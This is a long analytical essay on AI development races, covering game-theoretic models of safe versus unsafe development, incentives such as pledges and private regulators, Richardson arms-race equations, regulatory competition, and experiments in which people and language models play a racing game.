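In each round of a race, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c and moves it forward one step, while unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The race is W steps long, so a safe developer finishes in W rounds and an unsafe one in W/s. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that tie share it. In each round, the two rivals also split a smaller income b from lesser products in proportion to their speeds.

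A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2. The disaster does not affect its rival, so the risk is private.

There are three strategies:

- **Always Safe** takes precautions in every round.
- **Always Unsafe** never takes any.
- **Conditionally Safe** starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

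### Three zones in a short race

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. *To regulate or not* uses a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an income of 4. Leaving out the small amounts, the average payoffs per round are:

- 50 for each developer if both are safe, because they share the prize
- 50s(1 − p) for each if both are unsafe, because they finish s times as fast but may lose everything
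- 100s(1 − p) for an unsafe developer against a safe one
- 0 for a safe developer against an unsafe one.

The developers as a group do better if everyone is safe when 50 is more than 50s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe play spreads is a separate matter. It usually does if safe developers earn more when the two strategies are equally common. A safe developer then meets a safe rival half the time and averages 25. An unsafe one averages 75s(1 − p). Safe play therefore spreads if

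p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows what happens below, between and above them.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game | What spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Deadlock | Unsafe play, and the developers earn more from it |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe play, though all would earn more if all were safe |
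| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Stag hunt | Usually unsafe play, because safe play pays better only if more than 82% are already safe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Stag hunt | Usually safe play, because it pays better once 18% are safe |

*To regulate or not* calls the area below 0.33 the innovation zone, between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, and above 0.78 the compliance zone. Modelling imitation adds most in the stag hunt, where equilibrium analysis shows only that either outcome is stable. The imitation model also predicts which one a population will usually reach.

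The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers in each race. A safe developer wins a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, which is less likely in a larger group. With five developers, the zone's upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while its lower boundary stays at 0.33.

### Why copying a rival's last move does not help

In a short race, Conditionally Safe does no better against unsafe developers than Always Safe, because it responds too late. A Conditionally Safe developer falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round. It then moves at the same speed, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, a quick response removes the temptation to race.

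If a lead of half a step is enough to win, though, the compliance zone is less secure than it looks. The risk of disaster depends on the share of rounds in which a developer plays unsafe, so a developer that cut corners in one round out of 100 would beat an Always Safe rival while facing a risk of at most 1%. *To regulate or not* leaves this strategy out.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) interprets a laboratory experiment using a model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival's last move. When developers respond strongly to success, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the fourth strategy at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. The races are short, with a minimum of five rounds, so one unsafe round is a larger share of the total than it would be in a race of 100. Even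 so, a model that includes only developers who are always careful or never careful can miss the most successful behaviour.

### When the prize is far away

If the race lasts a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers get most of their income from lesser products. When two developers share an income of 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1, each earns 1 if both are safe and 2(1 − p) if both are unsafe. The group therefore earns more from unsafe play if p is below 0.5.

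Conditionally Safe developers now do well, because losing the first round hardly matters. According to the formulas in *To regulate or not*, they take over once p exceeds 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are therefore more careful than is good for their earnings, the reverse of the dilemma in a short race. The paper concludes that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in this range.

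That conclusion partly depends on an odd feature of the formulas. A Conditionally Safe developer that meets an unsafe rival copies the rival for almost the entire race, but the formulas give it no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would take over only above 0.5, and the conflict would disappear.

Monitoring can create another conflict, which does not depend on this feature. Suppose unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and earn nothing in a round when they are. Always Safe then takes over at any level of risk, although the group would earn more from unsafe play when p is below 0.33. *To regulate or not* finds that less monitoring would improve welfare here. But "welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff, which includes what they save by skipping precautions and leaves out anyone else's losses.

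### When should a government step in?

In the short race, a rule that makes every developer play safe helps in the middle zone of risk. It raises each developer's payoff from 37.5 to 50 when the risk is 50%, but lowers it from 60 to 50 when the risk is 20%. Above a 78% risk, developers usually become safe without a rule.

A government would therefore need to know which zone it is in. *To regulate or not* points to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then the technology is hard to control.

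When cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), an unnecessary rule reduces their payoff by at most a third, while failing to regulate in the middle zone can leave them with up to two-thirds less than they would earn if all were safe. But if cutting corners tripled their speed, an unnecessary rule could also reduce their payoff by up to two-thirds.

The case against regulating in the lowest zone also depends on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, and gain only by getting it sooner. Counting this way makes sense for companies that release one product and immediately start on the next, but less sense for a single race to superintelligence. If only the prize counted, the innovation zone would disappear, because safe play would be better for the group at any risk above zero. Safe play would spread by itself only at risks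 above 0.67.

### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Several follow-up studies look for measures that would work even if nobody knew the zone. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. A company might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it.

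Punishment can work even when it is very inefficient. Suppose it brings both the punisher and the unsafe developer to a complete halt. They then earn almost nothing from racing each other, so the outcome depends on whether punishers earn more among themselves (50 each) than unsafe developers do among themselves. The same comparison determines what is best for the group, so punishers take over throughout the middle zone but not in the lowest one. However, if punishment slows the unsafe developer a lot and the punisher only a little, the punisher can go on to win the prize. Punishment then spreads even where the risk is low, and developers become too cautious.

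Safe developers could instead reward one another, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If two developers who reward each other each gain a net 1.5 steps per round, their strategy spreads against unsafe play at risks above 0.44 instead of 0.78, according to Han and colleagues' formula. But a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any does better, so it displaces the ones that give them. Unsafe developers can then return, and the cycle starts again. Rewards do no harm in the lowest zone, so Han and colleagues recommend them when the risk is unknown, and punishment when it is clearly high.

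Voluntary pledges look more promising. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can pledge to each other to play safe before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a developer then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, but a developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

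Most of the developers willing to promise will play unsafe against a rival that refuses, so refusing doesn't win a developer the easy victory worth 75 or 120 in the table. It must choose between a safe race worth 50 and an unsafe one worth 60 if the risk is 20%, or 37.5 if the risk is 50%. It therefore refuses at 20% and promises at 50%, which is what the group would want. No regulator has to estimate the risk, although the developers' own experience has to reflect it.

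Pledges can still fail. Han and colleagues find that when punishment is inefficient, some developers promise and then cheat. Their developers can see what a rival did in the previous round, which a real company often cannot. The study covers only pledges between two developers and leaves larger groups to future work. A pledge that suits both developers also may not suit anyone else, since at a 20% risk the developers would rightly refuse it even if most of the harm fell on outsiders.

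### How to pay a private regulator

Governments could also require AI companies to hire private regulators, which would compete to develop better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds these regulators to a model of the race. In its main example, a regulator that invests in good tools is worse off by 1 but catches 60% of unsafe companies, while one that doesn't invest catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have and adjust their behaviour.

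Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to reward good regulators, because companies facing a good regulator play safe, leaving nobody to catch. The good regulator ends up worse off than a bad one by the 1 unit it invested. Over time, regulators stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues suggest paying every regulator 1.2 and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. A good regulator whose companies play safe then keeps 0.2, while a bad regulator whose companies exploit it ends with 0. With this scheme, many but not all regulators in the middle zone invest. It causes some unnecessary caution at low risk, especially if detection is very good. The government must also do some monitoring itself to find unsafe companies that the regulators missed.

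### What if some developers have more connections?

Any two developers can meet in the original model. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places them in networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. If everyone has four neighbours on a grid, little changes. But if a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe play becomes much less common in the middle zone.

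Well-connected developers, or hubs, matter because they take part in more races. Cimpeanu and colleagues add up a developer's payoffs from all its races, so a hub surrounded by safe neighbours earns a lot and many others copy it. When they divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, most of the benefit disappears. The result therefore depends on hubs earning more, not just on their having more links.

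Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the middle zone of a short race, converting these hubs sharply reduces unsafe play among the other developers. When risk is low, unsafe play falls much more gradually, so unnecessary caution is less likely. In a long race, making just the best connected of 1,000 developers permanently safe usually makes everyone safe, even where unsafe play would have earned more.

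This result is far more encouraging than that of Gan's model, in which one careful lab mostly helps its rivals to win. The results differ because developers in the network model copy a successful hub, whereas Gan's labs calculate what they can gain from the careful lab's caution. Gan's model seems closer to the race between the leading AI companies, because there are only a handful of them and they all compete with one another, so none is a hub in the network sense. The network results may apply better to the many smaller companies that build products on the leading models.

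### What if the disaster hits everyone?

The weakest assumption in all this work is that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer. *To regulate or not* tests this assumption by letting a disaster also destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. In a short race, this change does not move the zones. But a safe developer that loses the race has earned only a small income from lesser products, so a disaster has almost nothing to destroy. The test leaves out disasters that take away more than the developers won in the race.

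The model can be extended to include one. Suppose that a disaster destroys the prize and also does further harm worth H times the prize. If both developers are unsafe, they share a single probability p of causing it. The group, now including anyone else who is harmed, then does better with safe play if

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + H).

When safe play spreads depends on who bears the harm. If it falls equally on the two racers, the boundary is

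p > (1 − 1/(3s))/(1 + H/3).

If it falls equally on all developers, including those in other races, or only on outsiders, the boundary stays at 1 − 1/(3s). The table gives the resulting dilemma zones for s = 1.5.

| Further harm | Shared by the two racers | Shared by all developers, or borne by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Twice the prize | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.11 to 0.78 |
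| Ten times the prize | 0.03 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.78 |

When a disaster harms only the developers in the race that caused it, greater harm makes safe play spread more easily. Pairs with an unsafe member visibly do worse than careful pairs, so developers in other races copy the careful ones. If the harm falls equally on all developers, its size doesn't affect their behaviour. Developers copy whoever is more successful, and the harm lowers either everyone's payoff by the same amount or nobody's, so unsafe developers still look more successful than safe ones.

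The innovation zone almost vanishes in both cases. Under private risk, a 10% chance of disaster is worth accepting if cutting corners makes development more than about 11% faster. If the further harm is ten times the prize, no gain in speed justifies that risk. The advice not to regulate when risk is low therefore applies only to disasters that mostly hurt whoever causes them. Bova and colleagues make a similar exception, saying that governments should put reducing risk ahead of avoiding over-regulation when AI could do great harm to others.

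*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) reaches a related result with a different model. The model divides 100 AI researchers into groups, whose members can follow an ethical guideline at some sacrifice or ignore it. If too few follow it, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. In a large group, one member's choice hardly affects the risk of this loss, so those who ignore the guideline do better and others copy them. In a small group, a member who follows the guideline is more likely to save the group from the loss, and this behaviour can spread if the sacrifice is small and the expected loss is large.

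LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend agreements within small groups, such as individual laboratories. These could work for harms that stay within the group, but not for a disaster that reaches everybody, because a laboratory that kept its agreement would suffer as much as one that had none.

These models also assume that developers survive to race repeatedly and learn from those who did well. Developers could not learn this way from a disaster that ended the industry, and before it happened, the unsafe ones would be the ones worth copying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may be more forward-looking than the imitators in their model. If so, models with a shared hazard describe such a disaster better, because firms in those models foresee the danger and slow down.

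## What changes when the race has no finish line?

Most of the models so far end when somebody builds the decisive system or causes a disaster. Military competition has no such end point. A state that fields better AI weapons this year has to expect its rivals to field better ones next year, and what matters is its strength relative to theirs. Governments competing to attract AI companies are in a similar position, since a company that moves to one country can later move to another.

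### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, a state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that making a rival less safe is not obviously bad, because it may deter the rival from attacking. But if the rival responds by arming too, both states may end up with the same balance of power as before and less money for everything else.

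The rivals may also end up with a worse kind of war. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre gives the example of poison gas. Germany developed it in the First World War partly because it feared French work on similar weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much from it.

The dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then protect itself without threatening anyone. It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could destroy command centres and nuclear weapons very quickly. A state that feared this could no longer count on retaliating after a nuclear attack, and nuclear deterrence depends on that ability. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that in Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have meant ruinous losses for massed armoured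 attacks, which favours the defender. It concludes that arms races will probably intensify, but that the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war is uncertain and may be modest.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows the armaments of two countries, x and y, over time:

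dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's armaments grow. The term ky is its reaction to the other country's armaments, and ax is "fatigue", the burden of the arms it already has. The constant g is its grievance, which makes it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second equation describes the other country in the same way.

Suppose the two countries are alike, with a = 1 and g = 1. If they start with the same level of armaments, x, each country's armaments grow at a rate of (k − 1)x + 1. If k is below 1, growth stops when x = 1/(1 − k).

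| Reaction to the rival (k) | Where each country's armaments settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | Nowhere: they grow by 1 per year for ever |
| 1.5 | Nowhere: they grow faster and faster |

When k is 0.9, nine-tenths of each country's effort is a response to the other's. Neither country is better placed than if both had settled at an effort of 1.

A runaway race can happen without grievance. Suppose k is 1.5 and both countries are content, with g at −1. Each country's armaments then grow at a rate of 0.5x − 1, so they shrink if both start below 2 and grow without limit if both start above 2. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, explains that this led Richardson to think people mistake much defensiveness for aggression.

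Adding a third country can also make a stable race unstable. If k is 0.6, two countries settle at 2.5 each. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2 and the build-up never stops. The United States, China and Russia could therefore be in an unstable race even if any two of them would be stable without the third.

Richardson also tried equations in which a country responds to the gap between its rival's armaments and its own. These always settle, because a country that has caught up has nothing left to respond to. In the example, each country settles at 1 however strongly it reacts. He considered this version inadequate because real arms races do occur. It becomes more realistic if each country wants to be ahead. If each wants a lead of 1 and closes the gap to that target at a rate of 4, both settle at 5 and neither is ahead. Wanting superiority leads to much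 higher armaments than wanting parity, but they still don't grow without limit as long as fatigue restrains them.

### How good is the evidence for the model?

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. On that line, spending of £195 million would have stayed constant, and every £100 million above that level added £73 million to the yearly increase.

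The fit is striking, but it rests on four points, and other causes could produce the same line. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that accelerating growth could also come from arms industries within each country, or from both sides responding to a third party. Later studies have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

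The model also contains no decision to go to war, and no one in it plans ahead. Richardson said it describes what people would do "if they did not stop to think". It is therefore more useful for showing how a build-up can reinforce itself than for predicting what governments will do.

Nobody appears to have fitted these equations to military AI. One obstacle is that x has no obvious measure. Spending, the natural choice, is hard to count because much military AI is hard to separate from other software. An estimate that Scharre cites put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In October 2025 he still put the share at barely 1%. A common definition of an arms race requires total military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, so spending on AI could grow very fast without meeting it.

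A short record would also make it hard to tell a race that will level off from one that won't. If two countries start from nothing, each has 2.6 after three years when k is 0.9, and 3 when k is 1. Although the build-up levels off at 10 in the first case and never stops in the second, the difference at this stage is too small to detect with three years of rough estimates.

The closest formal work is about other contests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race between attackers and defenders in finance with a pair of equations like Richardson's, in which a boundary separates races that stay contained from races that run away. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models AI in cyberattack and defence, and compares how much an extra unit of AI helps each side. Part of the attacker's benefit comes from making existing defences less effective,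 so it grows with the amount the defender has already invested. For example, if a unit of the attacker's AI makes each unit of defence 10% less effective, this adds 0.5 to the ratio of the attacker's benefit to the defender's when the defender has invested 5 units, and 1 when it has invested 10. Investment in defence can therefore make further attack more worthwhile, which is one possible reason for the positive reaction that Richardson assumed.

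SETA's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024) applies three models by the international relations scholar Barry Buzan to the rivalry between the US and China. In the action-reaction model, states arm in response to their rivals. The other two attribute arming to a country's domestic structure and to advances in technology itself. The cause matters for policy, since a state that arms for domestic reasons won't stop just because its rival does.

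### Hasty fielding and shorter decisions

Scharre thinks competition in military AI could do harm even without an arms race. One danger is that armed forces automate more and more decisions because their rivals' machines react faster than people can. Each side would be acting sensibly, but commanders could lose the ability to limit or end a war. Chinese writers have described a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

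Financial markets show how this can happen. Trading programs that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Armed forces have no regulator above them to impose such a halt. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, an article for the American National Defense University, Annett expects decision speed to be decisive and warns that the emphasis on it leaves less room for international norms.

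The other danger is that armed forces skip tests. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Its developers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused the crash that killed 19 of the 30. This is good evidence that haste causes accidents but weak evidence about races, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

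Armed forces also have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but they accept more accidents than most organisations do. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents caused nearly a third of deaths among American service members. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from the first idea to its first operational deployment, yet production began before the first test flight.

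In 2021 Scharre advised governments to invest in testing and to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", which might encourage others to cut corners. American policy has since moved the other way. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a phrase he did not define. He ordered that:

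- the armed forces should be able to use new AI models within 30 days of their public release
- this speed should be a primary criterion in buying models
- officials should report every month on how fast they deploy AI
- a "Barrier Removal Board" should be able to waive any requirement not set by statute.

These are orders, so they don't show that anyone has fielded an unsafe system. But they come close to the trade of safety for speed that race models assume, and a 30-day limit leaves little time to test a model for military use.

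Hegseth was less clearly reacting to a rival. He wrote that the United States was already ahead, attributed the race to the pace of commercial AI, and aimed most of his orders at the department's own bureaucracy. This fits Buzan's other two explanations at least as well as it fits action and reaction. If those explanations are right, Chinese restraint alone would not slow the American programme much. The strategy could still start a spiral if Chinese officials read it and decide to move faster.

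### What if a state values being ahead?

Richardson's equations have no goals in them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, instead give each state a goal that includes its rival's capability:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability.

The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) is above zero, so each state loses when the other gets stronger. Catalini and colleagues add that work on alignment, which keeps AI doing what people intend, slows capability gains. They conclude that states are in a prisoner's dilemma and will cut alignment to the lowest workable level. They argue that states underweight the danger of misalignment because it lies in the future, while defeat by a rival seems immediate.

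The paper describes this part as a sketch, and an example shows what is missing. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 6 if it is careful about alignment and 10 if it is careless.

| ψ | Both careful | Careless alone | Careful alone | Both careless | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | One side's gain is the other's loss |
| 1.5 | −3 | 1 | −9 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

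Being careless adds 4 to a state's security whatever ψ is. States would therefore neglect alignment even without rivalry, when ψ is zero, because the formula includes a benefit from capability but no penalty for misalignment. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's capability more than it values its own.

Adding a cost of misalignment gives a result closer to what Catalini and colleagues have in mind. Suppose each careless state imposes an expected loss of D on both states. A state is careless if D is below 4, again whatever ψ is, but both would be better off careful if D is above 2(1 − ψ). They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when D is between 2 and 4 without rivalry (ψ = 0), and between 1 and 4 when ψ is 0.5. Rivalry widens the range of losses for which both states are careless but would be better off careful, without making either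 more likely to be careless.

Rivalry would reduce alignment work if a disaster wiped out whatever the states had, leaving both with 0. Without rivalry, a state would be careless when the other was careful only if this added less than a 40% risk of disaster. With a ψ of 0.5, it would accept up to 57%, because rivalry halves what a careful state has to lose. Rivalry here works much like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. So whether rivalry reduces alignment work depends on how a disaster affects the states, which Catalini and colleagues leave out.

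Their conclusion also holds only if alignment work slows capability progress. Some of this work speeds it up, in weapons as in commercial products, since an army can't make much use of a weapon it can't control.

### Why would a government weaken its AI rules?

Governments can also compete through their laws. In 1974 the law professor William Cary accused Delaware of leading a "race to the bottom" in American company law by writing rules that suited managers in order to attract companies. Other scholars replied that investors avoid badly governed companies, so states may compete to write better rules.

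AI gives governments a stronger temptation, because the country that hosts a developer gets the jobs and taxes while the harm from its products can fall anywhere. But this depends largely on how a law decides whom it covers. Suppose there are two countries, hosting the whole AI industry is worth 10, and unsafe products would do 8 in harm, split equally between the two. If the same rules apply everywhere, each country hosts half the industry.

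| Rules apply to developers | Both strict | Lax alone | Strict alone | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| based in the country | 5 | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| selling in the country | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the top row, the whole industry moves to the lax country, which gains 5 and suffers 4 of the harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, moving doesn't free a developer from the strict country's rules, so the lax country attracts no developers and exposes its own people to harm. Each country therefore does best with strict rules, whatever the other does.

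Strict rules in one market may even spread to others. If making two versions of a product is expensive, a developer will sell the safer one everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the seat of the European Union's main institutions. The effect is strongest when a market is too large to abandon and companies can't easily serve it separately. Foreign governments may also copy the rules, and companies that already comply have a reason to support this.

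The weak point is that a company can refuse to sell. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. In the example, a country whose people would lose more than 4 by going without the product would do better to relax its rules. Companies can also offer different versions in different places more easily with software than with, say, cars. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), who predict mostly fragmented rules around the world, with occasional harmonisation.

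The temptation also depends on how much rules slow companies down. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. One review it cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. If AI rules are similar, a government gains little by dropping them. But a factory owner who complies with a pollution rule does not usually risk losing a market to a competitor who launches a few months earlier, so the comparison may understate how much delay hurts an AI company.

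### Did competition weaken the rules in 2025 and 2026?

A delay to a law is evidence of a race to the bottom only if the government would have kept to its timetable without foreign competition. Officials may also delay because they aren't ready, or because domestic companies lobby against the law. Politicians can mention a foreign rival in any of these cases.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, probably in part because of competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that in April 2025 the European Commission published a plan to make the EU a global leader in AI and stressed its need to be more competitive. But the technical standards for complying with the duties were also late, which would have been a reason for delay even if Europe had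 no rivals.

Two further facts suggest that the EU was not simply racing to attract developers. The Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, as in the bottom row of the table, so postponing its duties gives a company no reason to move there. The EU also did not postpone the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. A government that wanted to attract the leading AI companies would probably have relaxed those first. The postponement looks more like an attempt to help European businesses adopt AI and a response to a real administrative problem.

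American states have mostly moved towards more regulation. California has the most to lose if AI companies leave, because many of the leading ones are based there, but in September 2025 it required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with a law that its governor had revised to be closer to California's, and Illinois has also passed new AI laws. This looks more like rules spreading from a large market than a race to the bottom. Competition may still have kept the rules modest. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that some opponents had said could drive companies away.

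The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China. It did not become law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. These efforts would have been unnecessary if the states had been racing to the bottom.

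Federal policy fits the race to the bottom better, since officials openly defend it as a way to beat China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. But this doesn't establish that fear of China caused the policy. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* traces the argument about beating China back to 2017, and shows technology companies and their allies using it against antitrust, privacy and accountability rules, many of which the companies would have opposed anyway.

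Governments may also deregulate because of American pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the United States threatening to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressing its allies to deregulate. An ally may give way to avoid a dispute over trade or defence, without expecting to attract any AI companies. Tougher rules in rival countries would not reverse that kind of concession.

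### Which conclusions from races with a winner fail here?

In a patent race, or in Naudé and Dimitri's contest, a competitor that is far enough behind gives up. A state can't give up its defence in the same way. In Richardson's equations, a disarmed country with an armed or resented neighbour always starts to arm again. A large lead therefore doesn't end military competition, and the leader has to keep spending to maintain its lead.

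Rivals can't share military superiority through a windfall clause either, so their agreements have to limit what each side builds or make each side less afraid of what the other has. If both countries in Richardson's example lowered their reaction to the other's armaments from 0.9 to 0.5, each country's armaments would fall from 10 to 2.

One-sided restraint can achieve more in a race with no finish line than in a race for a single prize. In Gan's model, a careful lab loses almost any chance of winning and its rivals slow down only a little. In Richardson's model, if one country stops reacting while the other still reacts at 0.9, the restrained country settles at 1 and its rival at 1.9, compared with 10 each before. The restrained country then has about half its rival's armaments, which a government might find unacceptable. The result also assumes that the rival arms out of fear, and a rival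 that wanted domination would use the opportunity to pull ahead. A large market that adopts strict rules on its own runs less risk, since developers must comply or lose its customers.

Tan's suicide region does not arise in ordinary military competition, because states never reach a last moment when they must either deploy or let a rival go first. Restraint can therefore begin gradually, but it never becomes permanent, because either side can start building again and has a reason to do so with each new generation of weapons.

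## Do people and AI models race as the theories predict?

Researchers can put people or language models into small artificial races and check whether they respond to danger, to rivals and to falling behind as the theories predict. The races have to be artificial because nobody can run a race to superintelligence several times to see what changes the outcome.

### Does greater danger make players more careful?

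Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and had them race in pairs, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged about nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

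Playing Unsafe carried a risk of a setback only for the winner, or for both players if they tied. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

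Players also earned a little in each round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, in which both players do better if both are Unsafe than if both are Safe. The risk of a setback can make the whole race a different kind of game. The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

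| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Stag hunt |

Above a maximum risk of about 13%, both players earn more if both always play Safe. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma from about 13% to about 51%, but the experiment included no risks in that range.

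However, a little Unsafe play made sense even at the highest risk because, as in the evolutionary models, a single Unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round would carry a 10% risk of a setback and raise a player's average earnings from 59 to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting any data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, people played Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they played it.

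Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing these results. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, but that is weak evidence that people respond to danger. South Africans made up 69% of the new group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance.

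*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. The table compares five of these models with people and with the evolutionary model of the experiment, using the version in which players strongly imitate successful players.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
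| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The theory predicts a sudden switch to safety somewhere between 60% and 90%, but neither the people nor the models in the table made one. The Gemini models gradually became more careful, while people and the two GPT models hardly reacted.

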